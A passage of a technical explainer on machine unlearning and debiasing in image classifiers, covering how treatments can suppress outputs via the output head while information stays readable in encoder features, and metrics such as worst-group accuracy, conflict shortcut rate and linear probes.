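# Functional restorability: testing whether unlearning or debiasing removes information from a model's representations

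## Encoders, output heads and what it means to remove information

Machine unlearning methods change a trained model so that it loses something it learned, ideally with less computation than retraining from scratch. Debiasing methods stop a model from relying on a cue that happened to accompany the right answer in its training data. People want both kinds of method because of privacy law, copyright disputes and training data that turns out to be wrong or skewed.

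Information often remains in a treated model even when its outputs suggest that it is gone. People judging such a model mostly see evidence about its outputs, for example that it no longer names the deleted class or no longer fails when the cue is missing. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. After unlearning with a method called SSD, the model labelled none of the forgotten class's images correctly. A new linear classifier, trained on the numbers that the same model computes just before its last layer, labelled 70% of them correctly.

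### The two parts of a classifier

Both figures can hold for one model because a classifier has two parts. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, write it as

f(x) = Wφ(x) + b

Here x is the input image and φ is the encoder, which makes up nearly all of the network. Its output φ(x) is the feature vector, a list of d numbers. The output head consists of W, which has one row of d weights for each class, and b, which has one constant for each class. The score for class k is the dot product of the k-th row of W and the feature vector, plus the k-th constant, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. In ResNet-50, the image network used in most of the shortcut experiments, d is 2,048.

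None of those 2,048 numbers has to represent something a person could name, because information is encoded in directions in the feature space. If photographs with water tend to lie on one side of that space and photographs with land on the other, the features contain information about the background, whether or not the head uses it.

The head uses very little of this space. With two classes, the prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, and that difference depends only on how far the feature vector lies along one direction. The vector can move any distance at right angles to that direction without changing the prediction. In *Forgotten but Recognizable*, Cai, Kim and Joo (2026) first remove every direction that has no effect on the scores, because new classifiers could otherwise recover the forgotten classes from those directions.

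A treatment can therefore suppress an output without changing the encoder. Subtracting a large enough number from the k-th constant in b stops the model from ever predicting class k, but leaves every feature vector the same. Real methods are less crude, but Gao and colleagues show that they can also work by changing only the head. If the features of each class have gathered tightly around their mean, as tends to happen late in training, adjusting W and b alone can bring accuracy on the forgotten class close to zero and preserve it on the others.

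### Why a bird classifier learns the background

The running example is Waterbirds, a dataset that *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced to study misleading cues. Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new scenes, with 95% of the waterbirds in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. *Association Restoration Test* (Lu and Ji, 2026) lists the training images as follows.

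| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The background here is a shortcut, an attribute that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. The background matches the bird in 4,555 images (the aligned examples) and does not match it in the other 240 (the conflicting examples).

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all 4,795 images, and a rule that uses only the background already classifies 95% of them correctly. The 56 waterbirds on land account for about 1% of that average's weight. The background is also easier to learn than the bird. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) bases its method on the observation that a network with limited capacity to fit its data fits the groups where the easy cue works and fails to fit the rest.

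The figures from Sagawa and colleagues fit this account. After one pass through the data, their network's average accuracy on the training images was 86.2%, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever of the four groups fares worst, was 7.1%. By the end of training, it labelled every training image correctly. On new images, its average accuracy was then 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The network had fitted the exceptions in the training set without learning a rule from them that worked reliably on new images.

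The network also learns to recognise the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and then tested it on birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. For a network trained without any conflicting examples, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. Pretraining on ImageNet, a large general photograph collection, probably supplied some of these networks' knowledge of birds, though Kirichenko and colleagues report similar results on other datasets without pretraining. The features already contained the information needed to tell the birds apart, but the head gave too much weight to the background. A debiasing method can therefore correct the outputs by changing the weights in the head, while leaving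 the background information in the features.

### Forgetting a class and forgetting an association

Class unlearning makes a model stop recognising a whole class. The forget set is every training example of that class, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. Lu and Ji use "association unlearning" to mean disabling a learned link between a label and an attribute while the model can still predict the label. For example, after unlearning, a Waterbirds model must still distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, but it must no longer use a water background as evidence for "waterbird".

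A forgotten class had its own row in W and its own score, which can be suppressed and monitored. The background has no score of its own. It acts only by raising or lowering the scores of the two bird types, and both of those have to stay. The model is allowed to detect backgrounds; Lu and Ji check only whether the features of a single bird type still separate by background.

One experiment can combine the two kinds of unlearning. In *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025) put a red square in the corner of half the bird images in CIFAR-10, so that the square became a shortcut for "bird". They then used the marked images as the forget set and applied unlearning methods to bring the model close to one trained without them.

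Twelve methods recur in the experiments. ERM is the untreated baseline, the next three are debiasing methods, and the remaining eight come from research on unlearning.

| Method | What it does | Weights it changes |
|---|---|---|
| ERM (empirical risk minimisation) | Ordinary training: minimises the average loss | All |
| GroupDRO | Minimises the loss of the group that currently fares worst; needs group labels for the training data | All |
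| JTT (just train twice) | Trains one model briefly, then trains another that gives extra weight to the examples the first got wrong | All |
| DFR (last-layer retraining) | Retrains the last layer on a small set with balanced groups | Head only |
| NegGrad+ | Pushes the loss on the forget set up by gradient ascent while training normally on the retain set | All |
| Random labels | Trains on the forget set with random labels in place of the true ones | All |
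| SalUn | Restricts the unlearning updates to the weights that matter most for the forget set | A selection |
| SCRUB | Trains a copy of the model to diverge from the original on the forget set and match it on the retain set | All |
| SSD | Shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set, without retraining | A selection |
| Bad-T | Trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the forget set and the original model elsewhere | All |
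| UNSIR | Damages the class with noise built to maximise its error, then repairs the model on retained data | All |
| EU-k (layer reset) | Resets the last k layers and trains them afresh on the retain set | Last k layers |

Lu and Ji also adapt four of these to associations and call them A-NegGrad+, A-SCRUB, A-SalUn and A-SSD. Instead of a forget set, the adapted versions target how well the features predict the attribute within each label class.

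Most of the unlearning methods in the table set a target for the model's outputs on the forget set. Training can reach that target by changing any layer, and a small change close to the head may be enough.

### What the model does, what is readable, what is restorable

Three questions about a treated model need separate answers: how it behaves now, what information is readable from its features, and what information is restorable. Information is readable if a newly trained classifier can recover it from the features, and restorable if a small, specified intervention can make it drive the model's old behaviour again.

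Papers often conflate the last two. The usual tool for reading features is a linear probe, a new linear classifier trained on them while the encoder stays frozen. Because the probe learns its own weights, its success shows that the information is present, but not whether the model's own head would use it. A restoration test such as Lu and Ji's keeps the original head and alters the features, so it shows whether the information can still affect the output through that head.

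Information is deleted if it is absent from the features, and suppressed if it is still in the features but hidden from the output. Suppressed information may be restorable, or it may be decoupled, meaning it is still readable from the features but the output head no longer uses it.

A treated model may now correctly label a duck in a forest "waterbird". If no probe can distinguish a forest background from a lake using the model's features, that suggests deletion. If a probe can distinguish them, but the model still answers "waterbird" when the part of the features that encodes the forest is amplified, the background looks decoupled from the answer, at least for that intervention. If the answer changes to "landbird", the shortcut is restorable. Lu and Ji also allow for a case where the probe detects no background information but the shortcut behaviour still returns. They take this as a sign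 that the probe may have missed something, which is also a reason to treat a failed probe as weak evidence of deletion.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) finds that a small output can arise under a similar range of conditions. In the simple model it studies, a suppressed score sometimes remains useful, changing the bias sometimes cannot restore it, and training on the other outputs can weaken the internal representation itself. The paper also notes that a fixed encoder preserves its representation by construction. DFR does not change the encoder's features, so any background information found in them afterwards was already there.

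Terminology varies between papers. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reserve "deletion" for cases where class-specific representations are gone from every layer, which is stricter than requiring their absence from the last layer before the head. They use "suppression" for unlearning that has fallen short. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) use "suppression" for the goal of keeping certain content out of a generative model's outputs, so a working output filter counts as a success in their sense.

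### Two aims that removal can serve

One aim is to undo the influence of certain data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) define this formally in *Position*. Let D be the training data and F the forget set. Training involves chance, so each procedure yields a distribution over possible models. Exact unlearning requires the distribution of treated models to equal the distribution of models trained from scratch on D without F. Approximate unlearning requires the distance between the two distributions, measured on either weights or behaviour, to be at most some tolerance τ. Many evaluations compare only outputs, which is a weaker check. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) point out in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* that two models can produce the same outputs from different features.

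The other aim is to make a class or attribute unrecognisable. Cai and colleagues define this relative to a family of probes, each trained on the released features with the true labels, including those of the forgotten class. The class counts as unrecognisable if no probe in the family identifies more than a share γ of its test images. Their example is a face service that deletes a person on request but keeps releasing face features. A customer with photographs of that person could train a classifier on the features and identify the person again.

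Retraining without the data achieves the first aim by definition but can fall far short of the second. Cai and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, leaving out the classes to be forgotten. A linear probe on the networks' features still identified those classes 75.5% of the time, compared with 4.6% for a network with random weights, because a good encoder separates classes it was not trained on. The 70% that a probe recovered after SSD is therefore not enough on its own to show that the deleted data still had any influence.

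Conversely, Cai and colleagues' own method edits the features the model outputs and leaves the trained weights unchanged. This makes the class hard to recognise, but any effect the data had on the weights remains.

Bogen and colleagues draw the same distinction for generative models, using Spiderman as an example. Even if a developer removed every copyrighted picture of him from the training data and retrained, the new model might still produce something that looks like him by generalising from the remaining data.

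What counts as a good score also depends on the purpose. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), who introduced SCRUB in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, want the highest possible error on the forget set when the goal is to remove a bias. For privacy, they want the error to be only as high as a retrained model's, since an unusually high error can reveal that an example was in the training data and that someone had it deleted.

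When removing a shortcut such as the background, the target under the data-influence aim is a model trained on balanced groups, while the target under the unrecognisability aim is a set of features from which nobody can read the background. Yoon and colleagues would use the word "unlearning" only for the data-influence aim, and researchers still disagree about which aim should set the standard.

### The order of the tests

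An audit can start with the easiest test, which measures the model's current behaviour on each group. The auditor can then freeze the encoder and train a new output head, which shows what information is readable from the encoder's features. Even a model that never saw the data can score high on this test, so the auditor has to choose a reference model for comparison. If a shortcut is still readable, the Association Restoration Test amplifies it in the features and passes the result through the original head. A more invasive test puts parts of the original model back into the treated one. The last test trains the treated model further and measures whether the old behaviour returns and how quickly.

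## Measuring what the model does after treatment

An auditor can check a model's predictions on labelled test images without access to its weights or any further training. A treatment that fails this check has failed, whatever the model's features look like. The auditor groups the test images by label and attribute when the target is a shortcut, or separates the deleted class's images from the rest when the target is a class.

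### Accuracy by group

Let Acc(y, a) be the share of test images with label y and attribute a that the model classifies correctly. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these shares:

WGA = min Acc(y, a) over all combinations of y and a

WGA counts errors of every kind. To see whether the errors follow the shortcut, Lu and Ji also report the conflict shortcut rate. Let π(a) be the label that usually accompanies attribute a in the training data, so that π(water background) is "waterbird". Then

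CSR = (conflicting examples that the model labels π(a)) ÷ (all conflicting examples)

Here is an invented test of a bird classifier on 1,000 images:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land (aligned) | 700 | 693 | 99% |
| Landbird on water (conflicting) | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Waterbird on land (conflicting) | 50 | 22 | 44% |
| Waterbird on water (aligned) | 200 | 196 | 98% |

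The model gets 951 images right, so its average accuracy is 95.1%. Its WGA is 44%. Of the 100 conflicting images, it misclassifies 10 landbirds and 28 waterbirds, each time giving the label that matches the background, so its CSR is 38%.

The average is high because only a tenth of the images are conflicting. If the four groups were the same size, the same model would average about 80%. WGA does not depend on the groups' proportions. If the group accuracies hold, the model's expected accuracy on any mix of these four groups will be at least its WGA of 44%.

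Sagawa and colleagues arrived at WGA by seeking a model that would do well on every possible mixture of the groups. The worst mixture for any model consists entirely of its worst group, so the problem reduces to minimising the largest group loss, which is what GroupDRO does during training. WGA applies the same idea to accuracy. As on Waterbirds, ordinary training looked much worse by this measure on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the shortcut. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but WGA was 41.1%. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) credits this work and a later benchmark collection called WILDS with making WGA the standard target in research on shortcuts.

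WGA and CSR can disagree because CSR pools the conflicting groups, which lets the larger one dominate. Lu and Ji's untreated CelebA model has a WGA of only 36.7%, but its CSR of 13.6% looks harmless. The conflicting examples in their training data are 7,162 women without blond hair and 138 blond men. If the test images are similarly unbalanced, a model can fail on most of the blond men and still have a low CSR.

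WGA can mislead in the other direction. Suppose a treatment only adds a constant to the invented model's "waterbird" score. The model now classifies more waterbirds on land correctly and more landbirds on water incorrectly, leaving both groups at 62% accuracy. WGA has risen by 18 points, but CSR is still 38%, and changing the background moves the scores exactly as much as before. Marchenko and Somov found something similar in CivilComments, a dataset of online comments to be classified as toxic or not. The minimum accuracy over combinations of group and label mostly tracked how often the model answered "toxic". A gain in WGA is therefore more convincing when CSR falls with it.

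### Small groups and noisy minima

The worst group is often the smallest, like the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training data, and accuracy on a small group is hard to measure. For the validation and test sets, Sagawa and colleagues split each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds so that the rare combinations would have enough images. They could balance these sets because they made the images themselves. When they report average accuracy, they reweight the groups to match the training data. They warn that tuning on a skewed validation set would probably be harder and noisier.

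The standard error of a group's accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of images in the group. For an ordinary Waterbirds model with a WGA of 63.7%, Sagawa and colleagues give a standard deviation of 1.9 points, which corresponds to a group of about 640 images. With 56 test images, the standard deviation would be 6.4 points, and a 95% confidence interval would span about 25 points, which is larger than many differences between debiasing methods.

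Taking the minimum over groups also biases WGA downward. If a model is exactly 80% accurate in every group and is tested on 100 images per group, each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 points. The expected WGA is then about 76% with four groups and about 74% with ten. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) introduces image datasets that combine K classes with K visual styles, and it makes a general version of this argument for the resulting K² groups. With 64 groups, selecting models by their accuracy on the three worst groups almost always gave better results than selecting by the single worst.

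Reporting the best of many treatments raises the figure instead. Marchenko and Somov measured this effect for language model prompts rather than unlearning, but the statistic has the same form. On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts raised the worst group's balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracies on the two classes) by 1.9 percentage points over the starting prompt. They then resampled the test examples to estimate the gain if no prompt were truly better than the starting one. By chance alone, the best of 36 would still gain 2.7 points on average, which is more than the observed gain.

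They also found a real improvement that barely showed in worst-group accuracy (WGA), the minimum across groups. In a test of toxicity detection in six languages, one prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, initially the worst language, by 6.1 points. German then became the worst, so WGA rose only 2.4 points, too little to distinguish from noise. An auditor can avoid missing such an improvement by separately reporting the change for the group that was worst before treatment. The change in WGA can never exceed that group's change, because the new minimum is at most that group's new accuracy.

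Noise also affects which version of a model gets tested. Training produces checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), and their WGA can differ greatly, as it did between the first pass and the end of training in Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary Waterbirds network. Lu and Ji keep the checkpoint with the highest WGA on validation data and average their results over five training runs. Sagawa and colleagues choose their stopping point in a similar way for their main comparison.

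This works well only if the validation groups are large. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), a paper on learning rules that perform well across many groups, compares tuning by the worst group's loss with tuning by the overall loss. With 26,000 training points per run, tuning for the target measure was sensible. With 260, one of the algorithms tested could end up with a higher worst-group loss when tuned for that loss than when tuned for the overall one. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) builds the uncertainty into its stopping rule. Its method proceeds in rounds and stops when the estimated WGA falls more than

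1.96 × √(p\*(1 − p\*)/n)

below the best value so far, p\*, where n is the size of the worst group. At its Waterbirds value of 82.1%, a worst group of 100 images would put the threshold at 7.5 points, and the rule would ignore any smaller drop.

Selection favours checkpoints that scored well partly by chance, so the selected checkpoint's validation score is too optimistic, and only its score on separate test images should count. Selecting by true worst-group accuracy (WGA) also requires attribute labels for the validation images, even when the training method uses no such labels.

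### A check on published figures

WGA and CSR constrain each other, which lets a reader quickly check a table of results. With two classes, each image has only one wrong label, and on a conflicting image that is the label the shortcut suggests. CSR is therefore the model's error rate on conflicting images, whatever caused the errors, and its accuracy on them is 100 − CSR per cent.

That accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies in the two conflicting groups. A weighted average cannot be lower than its smallest member, and WGA is at most as large as that smallest member. It follows that

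WGA ≤ 100 − CSR

whatever the sizes of the groups. In the invented example, 44 is below 62. After the constant was added to the "waterbird" score, both sides were 62, because the two conflicting groups had become equally accurate and no other group was worse. With more than two classes, some errors on conflicting images may have nothing to do with the shortcut. CSR is then at most the error rate, so the bound still holds but is looser.

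The bound also holds for averages over training runs, because it holds in each run. Lu and Ji's results before restoration cover nine models on three datasets, and 26 of the 27 pairs of WGA and CSR figures satisfy it. The exception is JTT on SpuCoDogs, a dataset in which small dogs mostly appear indoors and big dogs outdoors. The listed WGA is 83.0%, but the listed CSR of 31.7% allows a WGA of at most 68.3%. Variation between runs (standard deviations of 3.9 and 2.4 points) cannot explain the discrepancy, because every run must satisfy the bound. Either one of the figures is wrong or the two come from different models or test images. Conclusions about JTT on that dataset should wait until the discrepancy is explained.

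The way CSR is derived also means that it can count errors the shortcut didn't cause. In a two-class task, if the model mistakes a blurred photograph of a waterbird on land for a landbird, that counts as a shortcut error even if the background didn't affect the prediction. Comparing the conflicting groups with the aligned groups of the same label gives some idea of how many errors would have occurred anyway. In the invented table, the model misclassifies 2% of waterbirds on water and 56% of waterbirds on land, so the background very probably causes most of the difference.

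### Forget accuracy and retain accuracy

For a deleted class, the two basic measures are forget accuracy, the share of the forgotten class's images that the model still labels correctly, and retain accuracy, the same share for all other classes. Gao and colleagues measure both on test images. Other papers report "unlearning accuracy", which is 100% minus the accuracy on the forget set, so a high number means successful forgetting. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2024) computes unlearning accuracy on the training images that the model is meant to forget.

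When a whole class is to be removed, forget accuracy should be zero, since a model retrained without the class never learns to predict that label. Retain accuracy should match the retrained model's. Nearly every method comes close on both. Jeon and colleagues compared twelve methods for removing one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18. Unlearning accuracy (100% minus forget accuracy) ranged from 98.1% to 100%, and test accuracy from 93.1% to 95.7%, so these measures barely distinguish the methods.

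Researchers therefore add finer comparisons with the retrained model. Two of them appear often:

- A membership inference attack tries to tell from a model's outputs whether an image was in its training data. In Jeon and colleagues' version, a small classifier first learns to distinguish retained training images from test images, mainly by how uncertain the model's predictions are. It then examines the forget set. The score is the share of forgotten images that it takes for training images.
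- The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares full probability distributions over the classes. If p is the treated model's distribution for an image, q is the retrained model's, and m is the average of the two, then JSD = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart.

For both, the aim is to resemble the retrained model, so the lowest membership score is not necessarily the best. The retrained CIFAR-10 model scored 10.6%. SalUn scored 0.01%, SCRUB 19.7% and Bad-T 68.2%, though Bad-T's result varied by more than 40 points between runs. Because the accuracies are so similar, Jeon and colleagues suspect that the rankings in earlier studies depended largely on membership scores and running times.

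### Passing the tests with the encoder unchanged

To test how much these comparisons reveal about a model's features, Jeon and colleagues built a method, called head distillation, that cannot remove anything from those features. It copies the original model and freezes the copy's encoder, so only the output head can change. The original model, with one alteration, then serves as the teacher.

For each training image, the method takes the scores from the teacher, which is the original model, and sets the forgotten class's score to minus infinity. Converting the scores to probabilities then gives that class a probability of exactly zero and scales up the others in proportion. For example, if the teacher gave an image 70% for "airplane", 20% for "bird" and 10% for "ship", and "airplane" is the class to forget, the new targets are 0%, 67% and 33%. The head is trained to reproduce these targets,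 with KL divergence as the loss. The targets were chosen because they closely resemble the output of a model that has never learned the class.

Head distillation took 6.2 seconds on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning on the retain set, random labels, gradient ascent, SalUn and a method that pushes many weights to zero took about 30 to 60 times as long. All six reached an unlearning accuracy of 100%. Head distillation came closest to the retrained model in the membership test and second closest in JSD, with comparable accuracy on the test set. An evaluator who saw only these results would have ranked it at or near the top, even though it kept the original encoder. Jeon and colleagues therefore developed the Information Difference Index, a measure of internal information.

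Gao and colleagues asked whether established unlearning methods need to change the encoder. They ran each method twice, once on the whole network and once on the output head only. The table gives their results for removing ten of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. The original model had a retain accuracy of 74.5% and a forget accuracy of 75.9%, while a model retrained without the ten classes had 76.5% and 0%.

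| Method | Whole network: retain / forget | Head only: retain / forget |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 74.5% / 65.0% | 73.5% / 0.0% |
| NegGrad+ | 70.8% / 0.3% | 66.9% / 0.0% |
| Random labels | 72.2% / 0.0% | 74.1% / 2.3% |
| SalUn | 72.9% / 0.1% | 74.0% / 4.2% |
| SVD | 73.1% / 55.6% | 74.1% / 50.6% |
| SCRUB | 74.6% / 0.3% | 74.0% / 0.0% |
| UNSIR | 73.6% / 14.6% | 74.3% / 0.5% |

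SVD suppresses directions typical of the forgotten classes without any training. It fails in both the full and head-only versions, so output tests do detect some failures. For the other methods, the head-only version usually does about as well as the full one. Retain accuracy is four points lower for head-only NegGrad+, and forget accuracy is slightly higher for head-only SalUn, but UNSIR and plain fine-tuning work much better in their head-only versions. On CIFAR-10, with one class to forget, all seven head-only versions brought forget accuracy to 0.01% or less and kept retain accuracy above 93%.

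These results show that an evaluator cannot determine from a full version's outputs whether it changed the encoder, though they do not prove that it left the encoder unchanged. Gao and colleagues also followed random-label unlearning on CIFAR-10 step by step. Forget accuracy fell almost to zero within the first few updates, while newly trained classifiers could still recognise the class from the features.

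Debiasing can also change a model's behavior without changing its representations. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the classification head, yet in Lu and Ji's experiments it raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 11.8% for the untreated model to 81.3%.

### Why changing the head is enough

Gao and colleagues base their explanation on neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. It appears in classifiers that keep training after they have fitted almost all of their training data. The feature vectors of each class gather around the mean of that class. The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible. Each row of the weight matrix W points in the same direction as the mean of its class. The head then picks the class whose mean is nearest to the image's features.

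With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(K − 1). For three classes that is −½, or 120 degrees, so the whole arrangement fits on a sheet of paper:

μ₁ = (1, 0), μ₂ = (−½, √3/2), μ₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Suppose that every image of class k has exactly the features μₖ, that the rows of W are w₁ = μ₁, w₂ = μ₂ and w₃ = μ₃, and that the constants in b are zero. An image of class 1 then gets the scores 1, −½ and −½, and the model labels it correctly. To forget class 1, replace w₁ with −μ₁ and leave everything else alone:

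| True class | Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 | Score for class 3 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −½ | −½ | 2 or 3 (tie) |
| 2 | ½ | 1 | −½ | 2 |
| 3 | ½ | −½ | 1 | 3 |

The model no longer predicts class 1 and still gets classes 2 and 3 right, so forget accuracy is zero and retain accuracy is 100%. However, no feature vector has changed, and reversing the sign of one row would completely restore class 1.

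The treatment has the small drawback of narrowing the margin by which the model classifies retained images correctly. For images of class 2, the margin over the nearest wrong class falls from 1.5 to 0.5, because the reversed row points partly towards them. This drop shrinks as the number of classes grows. With ten classes, a retained image scores 1 for its own class and only 1/9 for the forgotten one.

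Gao and colleagues prove that an actual unlearning objective leads to nearly this solution. Their Proposition 1 concerns NegGrad, which raises the loss on the forgotten class and lowers it on the others. They assume that the original model has collapsed, that the class means stay fixed during unlearning, and that a penalty keeps the weights small. If class k has to go, the best head then satisfies

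wₖ = −(1 − γ)μₖ for the forgotten class

wᵢ ∝ αμᵢ + βμₖ for every other class i

where α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1. The first line is the reversed row, slightly shortened. The second says that every retained row tilts a little towards the forgotten class's mean. This follows from the objective, since the loss on a forgotten image rises both when its own class's score falls and when the other scores increase.

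In the three-class example, suppose α = 0.9, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, and the second line is an equality. An image of class 1 now scores −0.9, −0.25 and −0.25, and an image of class 2 scores 0.45, 0.8 and −0.55, so the predictions are the same as in the table. Gao and colleagues' corollary covers the general case using angles. The forgotten row points directly away from the features of its own class, so their cosine is −1, the lowest possible value. Every other row has a higher cosine, so a model that picks the best-aligned row never picks the forgotten class for those images.

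Real networks only approximate these assumptions. Test images scatter around the class means, and methods that train the whole network can move the means too. Gao and colleagues therefore used various methods to unlearn a single CIFAR-10 class and then measured the alignment directly. They scaled each row of W and each centred class mean to length one and computed the distance between each row and the mean of its class, which is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The distance stayed about the same as before unlearning for the retained classes but increased markedly for the forgotten class. They call this feature-classifier misalignment and consider it the main reason the methods appear to succeed. The proof shows that misalignment is sufficient for forgetting at the output, and the measurements indicate that it usually occurs in these experiments.

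### Lowering a single constant

The derivation leaves out the constants in b. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, tested the crude treatment of subtracting a fixed number β from the forgotten class's constant, usually called its bias term. They call it BiasShift. (This β has nothing to do with the one in Proposition 1.)

| Dataset, one class forgotten | β | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Seconds |
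|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 93.2% → 0% | 95.5% → 96.1% | 0.018 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25 | 76.0% → 0% | 76.5% → 76.6% | 0.020 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 10 | 52.0% → 0% | 65.2% → 65.3% | 0.027 |

Subtracting 15 from the forgotten class's logit divides that class's odds by about 3.3 million on every image. Retain accuracy rises slightly because the model can no longer misclassify a retained image as the forgotten class. As β, the amount subtracted, grows, the output approaches the original model's output with the forgotten class masked. Head distillation trains towards this same target, so the 6.2 seconds of training are not needed to reach it. Zheng and colleagues judge BiasShift by accuracy and time, but it should also do about as well as head distillation in the membership test and in JSD.

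BiasShift leaves the forgotten class's constant in the head far below the others, so anyone who can inspect the weights can tell which class the owner wanted to remove. Zheng and colleagues also found unusually low constants in models retrained without the forgotten classes, so a low constant does not prove that a method is superficial.

Their explanation comes from the gradient of the usual training loss. For an image with true class y, the derivative of the loss with respect to the constant bₖ is

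pₖ − 1 if k = y, and pₖ otherwise

where pₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k. Gradient descent moves each constant against its derivative. It raises the constant of the true class and lowers all the others. A class that is missing from the training data is never the true class, so every step lowers its constant. The rows of W have no such fixed tendency, because their gradients are multiplied by the feature vector, whose entries vary from image to image. The exact course also depends on the optimiser and on penalties on the weights, but the direction of the push is the same for fine-tuning and for retraining. It may help explain why fine-tuning only the head on retained data was enough to bring forget accuracy to zero in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

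The constant can thus be low when the encoder never saw the class, and normal when the encoder has not changed at all. Zheng and colleagues propose two methods that keep the forgotten class's constant closer to those of the other classes. One reverses the gradient of that constant during a short round of training on the forget set, then repairs the model on retained data. The other adds a penalty when the constant falls below a set limit. Both methods make it harder to tell from the constants which class was forgotten, but they freeze the encoder, so every feature vector stays the same.

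BiasShift is most useful as a baseline. An auditor can apply it to the original model in a fraction of a second, then run the same output tests on that modified model and on the treated model. If BiasShift matches the treated model's score on a test, that score is not evidence that the treatment changed the features.

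## Training a new output head on the frozen features

BiasShift and head distillation pass the output tests without changing any feature vectors. To test the encoder, an auditor therefore has to exclude the treated head, usually by training a new head on the frozen features.

### The procedure

1. Pass each labelled image through the treated encoder and save its feature vector φ(x). The encoder's weights stay fixed, so one pass is enough.
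2. Discard W and b.
3. Rescale every feature to mean zero and standard deviation one, using only the images that will train the new head.
4. Fit a new classifier to the saved vectors and their true labels, including the label of the forgotten class.
5. Measure its accuracy on other images, separately for the forgotten and the retained classes.

The new classifier is usually a linear probe. It has the same form as the old head, Vφ(x) + c, and logistic regression chooses V and c to minimise the average loss on the labelled vectors, often with a penalty on large weights. Gao and colleagues also use a simpler rule, nearest class centre (NCC). It averages the feature vectors of each class to get a mean μₖ and assigns a new image to the class with the closest mean:

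predicted class = the k that minimises ‖φ(x) − μₖ‖²

This rule is also a linear head. The squared distance ‖φ(x) − μₖ‖² expands to ‖φ(x)‖² − 2μₖ·φ(x) + ‖μₖ‖². The first term is the same for every class, so the nearest class is the one with the highest score 2μₖ·φ(x) − ‖μₖ‖². Row k of the new head is 2μₖ, and its constant is −‖μₖ‖².

In the earlier three-class example, reversing a row of W made the model forget class 1. Under the NCC rule, an image of class 1 scores 2 − 1 = 1 for its own class and −1 − 1 = −2 for each of the others, so the new head classifies every image of class 1 correctly.

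On real features, a probe and NCC can disagree. A probe can give no weight to directions in which the features vary for irrelevant reasons. NCC weights all directions equally, so it works well only if the images of a class lie close together. If a probe recognises a class that NCC misses, the class can still be read from the features but no longer forms a compact cluster.

### Which images, and how many

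The new head should learn from examples that the encoder did not train on. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the heads of biased models on balanced groups, using either held-out examples or examples from the encoder's own training set. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy (WGA) was 92.9% with held-out examples and 90.2% with examples from the training set. The gap was wider on CelebA (88.3% against 80.7%) and CivilComments (70.1% against 58.0%).

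Their explanation is that an encoder has already fitted the rare examples in its training data, so the features of those examples differ from those of new images of the same kind. To check this, they trained an encoder without the rare groups and then used the rare training images only to train the head. On CelebA, WGA rose from 80.7% to 89.0%, even though this encoder was trained on less data. An auditor who fits a probe on the encoder's training images may therefore underestimate what can be read from the features.

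Small samples also make overfitting easy. A linear classifier on ResNet-50's 2,048 features can separate up to 2,049 points in general position under any labelling, even a random one. Kirichenko and colleagues had about 500 balanced images on Waterbirds, so a perfect score on those images would not have shown that the features encode the label. That requires testing on other images, where a penalty on the weights helps to raise the score. They used an ℓ₁ penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Without it, WGA on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. An auditor who fits a weak probe on little data could mistake the probe's failure for evidence that the information was deleted.

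### How strong the probe should be

With plenty of data, the risk is the opposite, because high accuracy may reflect the probe's learning more than the encoder's. Hewitt and Liang point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that has lost nothing of its input. For example, a strong enough classifier could learn to recognise airplanes from raw pixels, without any trained encoder.

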